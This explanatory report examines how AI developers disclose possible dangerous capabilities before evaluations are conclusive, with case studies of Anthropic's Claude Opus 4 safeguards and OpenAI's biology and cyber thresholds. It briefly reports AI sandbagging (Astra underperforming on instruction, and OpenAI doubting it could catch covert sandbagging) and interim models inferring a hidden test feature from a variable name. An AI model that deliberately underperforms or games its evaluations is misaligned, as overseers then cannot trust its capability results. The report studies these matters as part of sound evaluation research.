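# Disclosing possible dangerous AI capabilities before evaluations are conclusive

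## Capability thresholds and why tests often fail to settle them

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many of these companies have also published safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. After testing a model, the company makes a formal decision, called a determination, on whether the model has reached the threshold. Sometimes a company makes a public statement before the determination, called a preliminary disclosure, because the evidence suggests danger but is inconclusive. Readers then have to decide how much to do about a danger that the company has not confirmed.

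On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. On 1 September, 25 days after the public warning, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the "critical" threshold.

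### Who sets the thresholds and what they trigger

AI companies set their own capability thresholds, though California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had frontier safety policies in December 2025 and that nine of them had capability thresholds. Companies usually start from a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

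OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each area. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical level introduces a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Outside experts can advise, but an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

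AI companies mostly define capability thresholds in words. For biology, OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A test produces a score, so someone has to decide which score counts as "meaningful". Companies often set an indicative threshold, a score on one test that they treat as a sign, but not proof, that a model has reached the capability threshold. METR noted that a few companies, including xAI, rely more heavily on benchmark scores. This makes the decision easier, but a benchmark score doesn't settle the more important question of whether the model could help a novice build a weapon.

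### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, but one that fails might lack the ability or might have been tested badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

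Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, computing budget and training to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation can make a score misleadingly low, and so can refusals. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, so a model may score low on tasks it is able to do. Testers get around this with a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to address. OpenAI plans either to find elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

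In-house teams and outside evaluators also often work under intense time pressure because companies release models on commercial schedules, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Short tests are especially bad at finding rare successes. Kaur (2026) calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model produces a harmful output once in every 1,000 attempts, a test of 520 independent attempts has a 59% chance of missing it. The same calculation applies to a model that finds a working exploit once in 1,000 tries, and an attacker with a large computing budget can make 1,000 tries.

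Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's failure on a test is never strong evidence that it lacks an ability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. This seems too strong for misuse, as they partly concede. Evaluators only need to be better at eliciting abilities than the people who might misuse the model, not to find everything it could ever do. A company with a helpful-only model and the option of further training has a real advantage over those people, at least until someone steals the model.

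Kaur argues that testers can calculate how strong the evidence is when a model fails a capability test. To do so, they need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the ability, so they can measure how often their procedure detects it. Kaur found that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. For a threshold that no model has yet crossed, it is unclear where the reference model would come from.

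### Saturation and the distance from real harm

The opposite problem is saturation, when models score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart. METR measures models by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the interval was so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the test, leaving only a few very long tasks to separate one ability level from another. In the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model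 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Developers can and do write harder tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. But building a new test takes time, and the next model may saturate it too.

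Even an unsaturated test is only a proxy for harm in the world. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes increasingly realistic methods. The least demanding is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the company already considers safe. A more demanding method tests a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as hands-on laboratory work. The most realistic is to have novices carry out a harmless simulation of the threat, some with the model and some without. This measures uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using the resources they would otherwise have.

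Uplift depends on what a model is compared with, and companies don't always make that clear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises policies that compare new models with earlier AI systems instead of with people working without AI. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, these policies can treat each increase as acceptable while the total danger grows. Many thresholds also don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. OpenAI's biology threshold is better than most on both points because it specifies a novice and a 2021 baseline.

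The realistic studies are also slow. When Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, introduced the third version of its policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its pre-set capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected.

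### Rule-out and rule-in tests

The zone of ambiguity exists because few tests are good at both ruling out a dangerous capability and ruling it in. A dangerous model would almost certainly pass a rule-out test, so failing it is strong evidence that the capability is absent. Passing a rule-in test is strong evidence that the capability is present, because only a dangerous model would be likely to pass.

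McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on fixing problems in laboratory experiments, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% clearly lacks expert skill. A higher score is a reason to test further but only minor evidence of danger, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench.

An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. It runs a test that a capable model passes 95% of the time and an incapable one passes 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 models in the same position, 200 would be capable, of which 190 would pass and 10 would fail. The other 800 would be incapable, of which 240 would pass and 560 would fail.

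So 570 models fail, and only 10 of them are capable. A fail lowers the chance from 20% to about 2%. But of the 430 models that pass, 190 are capable, so a pass raises the chance only to about 44%. As a formula:

chance after a pass = (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 0.44

Failing the test is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than passing is that a model has it. An incapable model is 14 times as likely to fail as a capable one (70% against 5%), while a capable model is only about three times as likely to pass as an incapable one (95% against 30%).

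Changing the invented pass rates, with the starting chance still at 20%, shows what the problems described above do to the evidence:

| Test | Capable model passes | Incapable model passes | Chance after a fail | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test, good elicitation | 95% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| Same test, weak elicitation | 60% | 30% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Same test, near saturation | 95% | 90% | 11% | 21% |
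| Rule-in test | 40% | 1% | 13% | 91% |

When elicitation is weak, a capable model often fails, so a fail still leaves a one-in-eight chance that the model has the dangerous capability. When a test is near saturation, almost every model passes, so a pass raises the estimated chance by only one percentage point. A pass on a rule-in test is strong evidence of the capability, but such tests are difficult, slow and expensive. Anthropic's trouble in biology seems to be that models started passing the rule-out tests before anyone had good rule-in tests to replace them.

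Failing to rule out a capability is therefore far from showing that the model has it. Even if the model in the example passes the well-run test, it more likely than not lacks the capability. A company might be unable to rule out a capability it considers very improbable. Kaur bases the standard of proof on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the company should treat the model as safe only once the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. In the example, the odds are 1 to 56 even after a clean fail.

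A second fail on an equally good test would lower the odds to 1 to 784, but only if the second test was independent of the first. If both teams used the same poor prompts, the second result would add very little evidence.

### What the phrases commit a company to

Companies describe these situations in a handful of stock phrases, which run roughly from reassurance to alarm.

A company that says it has "ruled out" a capability is claiming that the capability is very probably absent and that its tests would have detected it if it were present. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its lighter safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under a rule like that, whoever wants the lighter safeguards bears the burden of proof.

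"Cannot rule out" means only that nobody has shown, to the company's standard, that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Taken literally, it is true of any model that nobody has tested. It is also true of a model with a 90% chance of being dangerous, and of one with a 2% chance if the standard is strict enough. Unless the company also discloses its standard and its evidence, a reader learns little more than that the company is unsure.

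Saying that a model "may meet" a threshold is logically the same as saying that one cannot rule it out, but in practice it suggests that some positive evidence has turned up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the Critical threshold. The words "preliminary evidence" commit OpenAI to having results that raised the probability. But OpenAI had already mentioned strong preliminary results in its statement eleven days earlier, so the change of wording doesn't necessarily mean that it had learned anything new.

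"Treated as" signals a precautionary classification, meaning that a company applies a threshold's safeguards without having established that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI used the phrase for an earlier model, released in February 2026, the first it "treated as High" in cybersecurity. A company can say this truthfully however likely it is that the model reached the threshold, and readers can check the claim by looking at the safeguards. The phrase doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is, although readers can easily take it to mean stronger evidence than "may meet".

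Saying that a model "meets" a threshold is a determination, and it commits the company to the threshold's whole definition. OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity has two alternative conditions. The model must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September that the released model "meets our Critical threshold", a claim that outsiders could in principle show to be false, whereas testing Astra could not have disproved a "cannot rule out" statement.

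### False alarms and late warnings

If a company warns of a dangerous capability before the evidence is conclusive, the model may turn out not to have it, but waiting until it is conclusive could delay a warning about a capability the model already has.

Much of the burden of a false alarm falls on the company. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and if Astra had fallen short of the threshold, some of that delay would have been unnecessary. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to cause users more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that the extra checks could stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. These burdens come from the precautions, which a company could take without announcing them. The warning itself may lead outsiders to spend effort on a threat that doesn't exist and to take the next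 warning less seriously. It can also benefit the company, since saying that a model may be dangerously good at hacking advertises its abilities.

A late warning mostly harms people outside the company, both the potential victims and those who could have prepared. McCaslin and colleagues point out that early evidence of a dangerous capability gives others lead time to put safeguards in place and speed up defensive technology. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore tend to wait too long, unless it valued the publicity. In Kaur's calculation, the standard of proof depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay, and the public has reason to choose a larger number for this than the company would.

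## Claude Opus 4 and the threshold that could not be ruled out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The safeguards were meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed that capability threshold, and called the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". OpenAI took a similar step two months later.

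Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting it from opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds defences against persistent misuse and against theft by sophisticated non-state groups. For Opus 4, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. It also added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' prompts and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons.

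### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's policy allowed a model to stay under ASL-2 only if the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds. To do this, Anthropic had to map the likely routes to catastrophe and produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't elicit those skills, and to forecast whether further training or better elicitation would soon change the results. If it couldn't make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

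The policy therefore treated a model as having reached the threshold when Anthropic did not know whether it had. In the invented example above, a company that upgrades its safeguards only on proof of danger would keep the lighter ones for a model that passed the rule-out test, while Anthropic's clause would require the stronger ones. Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2024 to replace tests specified in advance, which it thought could miss new risks or be too strict. But the policy never defined "sufficiently far" numerically, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough.

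Anthropic's own policy required the upgrade once the company found that it couldn't rule out the threshold, though the word "precautionary" makes the step sound optional. Anthropic had also decided on the upgrade in advance. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company chose to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet found them necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to start improving the safeguards through use. Outsiders could therefore infer little from the safeguards alone about how dangerous Opus 4 was, and needed the test results to judge that.

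### The evidence on biological weapons

A model crosses the threshold if it would give people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree significantly more help in obtaining and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon than the online resources of 2023 would. Anthropic assumes these people have funding and up to a year. It ran its own tests only for biological risks and relied on government partners for the other three.

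Anthropic's most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte staff marked the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, so Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 times. The figure for Sonnet 3.7 had been 1.53.

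Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but the company judged it "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. This was reasonable, given how small the groups were. If the true averages were 20% and 65%, both well within the margins of error, the uplift would be 3.25 times.

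The upper line, a fivefold uplift that would indicate significant additional risk, is harder to defend. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could go above 100%, where the two lines came from or how Deloitte marked the plans. If scores stop at 100%, the trial could have recorded at most a fourfold uplift. The trial could have helped to rule the capability out, but no result could have reached the upper line.

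Even with Claude's help, every participant's plan contained critical failures. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models, including helpful-only versions. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested, though that report is hard to weigh without knowing what they saw.

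The automated tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, five attempts allowed | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Beats experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
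| Laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Close on some |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A complete design that works and evades screening | Not reached | Not reached |

In the two virology tasks, the model designed the workflow and wrote laboratory protocols for a long process of obtaining a virus. Opus 4's 83% was above the rule-in bar, which suggests that it had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic wrote only that the two scores increased its level of concern. It had reason to be cautious, because a rule-in test is supposed to require "consistent, reliable performance" and 83% was the best of five attempts. An attacker who can't tell which of five answers is right would get much less help than a best-of-five score implies. Anthropic made this point about a different biology test, for which it preferred the average score.

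Other results were reassuring or uninformative. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, but Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. The virology questions with images were already saturated, since Sonnet 3.7 had also scored above the expert average.

These results are weak evidence that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, but they are too worrying to rule it out. Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI, likewise found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, partly because the tests barely covered hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. But they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the danger was plausible and the tests couldn't exclude it.

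### What Anthropic did rule out

Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under ASL-2, having ruled out the need for ASL-3. Its uplift was 1.70 times, not far above Sonnet 3.7's, and Deloitte's experts found the two models similar. But the case for ASL-2 had gaps. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, high enough that Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation, and the company noted that the model remained below the rule-in threshold. The uplift trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one released. Anthropic planned more testing and didn't expect it to change the decision. The decision was probably right, but the company seems to have treated awkward results more leniently here than with Opus 4.

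Anthropic also had to check that Opus 4 didn't need the next level, ASL-4. The relevant CBRN threshold is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Opus 4 scored clearly below the rule-out bar on four of six computational biology tasks. On the other two, a substantial share of the answers from the models tested scored above it, though Anthropic found that models could sometimes look up answers instead of working them out. On a creative biology test with no clear pass mark, Opus 4 averaged 45% and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41%, which Anthropic counted only as weak evidence. An outside expert who spent two days with Opus 4 thought it was unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree.

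This is thin evidence for saying "ruled out", especially since Anthropic called its own work on ASL-4 threats preliminary. But rough tests can be enough when a model is far from a threshold, and Opus 4 did barely better than its predecessor on these tests.

### What Kaplan told TIME

On the day of the release, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, spoke to TIME magazine about the possibility of someone trying to synthesise a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu. He said that "basically, our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but that it was close enough that the company couldn't rule the risk out.

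Kaplan and the system card agree on whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, since saying that something "might be possible" means it hasn't been ruled out. Kaplan also said that the model performed significantly better in the trials than internet search or earlier models, which fits the published numbers.

But "our modeling suggests" implies positive evidence for a particular catastrophe, and the published results support a narrower claim. Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but all of the plans had critical failures. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. Kaplan was presumably referring to that model. If so, it would be useful to know what probability it gave. Someone who read only the COVID quotation would think Anthropic had claimed much more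 than it formally did.

### The dropped commitment

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Specifically, it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would always have a way to detect the next level. On the day Opus 4 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had abandoned this promise.

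An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise covered both thresholds and warning-sign tests, and that the current policy did not include the tests. Anthropic did have some ASL-4 tests by then, since it published their results with the model, but one had no clear pass mark.

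Anthropic had removed the promise on 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the release. The policy document's change log records the decision openly. The company argued that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, and it promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its website summary of the same update mentioned only the new promise. Lovely's word "quietly" is therefore accurate for the website but not for the policy document.

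When Obsolete republished the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader offered a different defence: Anthropic might not technically have broken the promise, because it had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. This defence holds for the short version of the promise, since Anthropic never determined that Opus 4 had "reached" ASL-3. It is weaker for the detailed version, which applied once a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, whether or not Anthropic had determined that the model reached ASL-3. The defence would also let a company escape any promise tied to a threshold by never deciding whether a model had crossed it.

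A simpler defence is that the promise was no longer in force. But anyone who argues this concedes Lovely's main complaint, that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment shortly before it would have to keep it.

### A question left open

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return the model to ASL-2 if it turned out not to have crossed the threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month, but it warned that the decision takes longer the closer a model is to a threshold.

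Anthropic appears never to have announced whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In a later account of the release, it still called the safeguards a "precautionary decision", made because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. By February 2026, when it described the "zone of ambiguity" in biology, Anthropic had been running and improving the ASL-3 safeguards for nine months. It also had more capable models to assess and was moving away from fixed lists of safeguards for future levels. Because the safeguards were already built, the company probably had little to gain from determining whether an old model had required them.

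Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. Looking back in 2026, it concluded that its uncertainty about whether models had reached such thresholds had given it only a "weak external case" for asking them to act.

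## OpenAI's precautionary label for biology since July 2025

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI decided to treat its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI still described its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, in much the same way. In the meantime it had published several rounds of test results, and outside researchers had run the kind of laboratory trial that could in principle settle the question.

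### From "on the cusp" to High

OpenAI had predicted this step for months. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI rated it one level below High because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The *Deep research* system card added that several tests showed OpenAI's models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such threats, and that the company expected models to cross this line "in the near future". The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* repeated the passage in April, although OpenAI had determined that neither model reached High.

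"On the cusp" is more informative than "cannot rule out" because it places the models below the threshold but close to it. OpenAI also included a forecast, but gave no date or probability, so nobody could have said when it had failed.

On 18 June, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that the company expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). OpenAI said it was preparing safeguards such as monitors that block suspicious answers and training that makes models withhold practical detail. It acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. To learn more, it was investing in wet-lab uplift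 studies, in which novices attempt harmless tasks in a laboratory.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after its June notice. The notice gave governments and biosecurity organisations a little time to prepare, but it contained no test results, so they had to rely on OpenAI's own statement of how close the danger was.

### What the ChatGPT agent tests showed

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with the ability to operate a web browser and run programs. OpenAI justified the High label in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) by arguing that small gains could together carry a model over the threshold, even though each might look minor. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the new one was slightly better.

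This argument is a sensible answer to the problem of comparing each model only with the last one. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT agent was the model that crossed the threshold, because OpenAI could have made the same argument about o3.

The test results gave little sign of a jump. On troubleshooting questions in virology, a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model tested but below the median expert's 42%. On a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up by doing the work, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert's 63%. ChatGPT agent fell short of 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each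 question.

Outside experts were more concerned. Eight staff members of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found the model about as good as o3 on most tasks but better at those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten hard questions of this kind, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Part of the testing went wrong because the product started answering after a single short step of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, but those low scores are poor evidence of what the model could do.

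OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity specialists to each spend three to five hours using the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried as about 7.7 out of 10. They expected the largest gains to go to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. Inexperienced users would still lack practical skills, and the model made errors that could set back even "semi-experienced actors by months".

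OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but the specialists' strongest evidence was about people who aren't novices. The specialists also warned about resourceful, persistent novices. The results support OpenAI's claim that the model was near the threshold, and OpenAI was right not to claim more.

On 7 August, OpenAI used almost the same words in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for the reasoning version of GPT-5. SecureBio found that model broadly similar to o3. It scored 41.4% on SecureBio's virology test, against o3's 42.0%, and 53.7% on questions about human pathogens, against o3's 58.3%, but did slightly better than o3 on a very hard general biology test. OpenAI therefore treated GPT-5 as High even though it performed about as well as o3, which the company had placed below High four months earlier. The main change seems to have been in how much doubt OpenAI was willing to tolerate.

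### Astra's scores on the High tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed three more models that the company was "treating" as High in biology. Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of the skills a novice would need help with. Three were updated or unchanged from 2025. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5, consists of questions about errors in unpublished procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories.

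| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refuses many questions about biology. The refusal-adjusted score allows for this by counting every refusal as a correct answer:

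adjusted score = (correct answers + refusals) ÷ all questions

The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions. Astra's score of 63.3% corresponds to 38 correct answers and its adjusted score of 90% to 54, so it refused about 16 questions and got 6 wrong. The adjusted score is an upper bound because it counts every refusal as correct, and Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. But it needed only 10 of the 16 to reach 80%. SecureBio uses a less extreme correction, which leaves out refused questions. By that method Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%, and still passed.

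The adjustment gives an upper bound only on the effect of refusals. Better elicitation might still raise the score, and the adjustment can't correct for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. Astra's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to underperform, and the company concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following an instruction, this result doesn't show that it sandbagged on the biology tests.

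Testing a helpful-only model would have removed much of the guesswork. OpenAI had one for Astra and reported that model's scores on the tests for the Critical threshold, so it is odd that the company relied on refusal adjustment for the High tests.

Astra exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. The evidence is weaker than this count implies, because OpenAI thinks that two of the three tests, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated and is considering retiring both. The virology result is more convincing, but GPT-5 had already scored above 31% on SecureBio's version in 2025. On ProtocolQA, Astra's range was 41% to 45%, and even the upper bound is well below the threshold. That range is barely different from the 43% OpenAI reported in April 2025 for a helpful-only o3 with web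 access, a figure it later lowered after removing more leaked answers.

OpenAI's thresholds are also somewhat inconsistent. In 2025 it described 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, but in 2026 it called the same figure the 80th-percentile expert's score. For tacit knowledge it used the consensus score of 80%. If it had used the 80th-percentile figure of 63% from its earlier system cards, Astra would have narrowly passed even with every refusal counted as a failure.

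SecureBio's results show progress more clearly. Between GPT-5 and Astra, scores rose from 41.4% to 57.8% on its virology test, from 53.7% to 65.9% on human pathogens and from 47.6% to 61.6% on the very hard biology test. The comparison is rough because the Astra scores exclude refused questions, but SecureBio reported few or no refusals from GPT-5 on these tests. Astra is probably more likely than GPT-5 to have reached High, though OpenAI gives both the same label.

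### How far Astra was from Critical

OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology concerns a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without human help. With Astra, the company retired two of its three tests for this and added three new ones. All four of the current tests ask the model to predict the results of biological experiments:

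| What the model predicts | Cut-off | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of viral vectors | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of viruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Publishing the scores beside the cut-offs is better than announcing only that a model is "below Critical", because readers can check whether the next model gets closer. On the viral vector test, Astra was about three-quarters of the way from a simple baseline's score of 0.29 to the cut-off, but it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. On the human protein test, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40.

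The cut-offs are less well supported than the scores. OpenAI called them preliminary and said they were difficult to set. For three of the tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Readers would need to know how widely those experts disagreed to tell whether 0.75 is a firm cut-off or the middle of a wide range. A score of 0.45 also doesn't mean that a model is 60% of the way to Critical, because nobody has shown how these scores relate to the ability to design a weapon.

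The two retired tests show how such measures can fail. OpenAI had based the tests' cut-offs partly on a survey of 20 experts. The company later noticed that some interim versions of the model had inferred a hidden feature of one test from a variable's name. The other test compared the model's designs with a computer program's predictions, so it couldn't show whether the designs would work in reality.

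Astra scored far below the cut-offs on three of the four current tests, so the decision not to treat it as Critical looks reasonable. But SecureBio saw progress in related work. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance when it tried to reproduce biological AI models from scientific papers, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading the screening that guards against misuse, although SecureBio's experts weren't sure the answer would work in practice.

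### Trials in real laboratories

OpenAI wrote that wet-lab uplift studies, which measure whether novices can use a model's knowledge to do laboratory work, "may ultimately change" its conclusion about Astra and the High threshold. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it remained unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

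Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. In an earlier version of the set-up that used audio and video, ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

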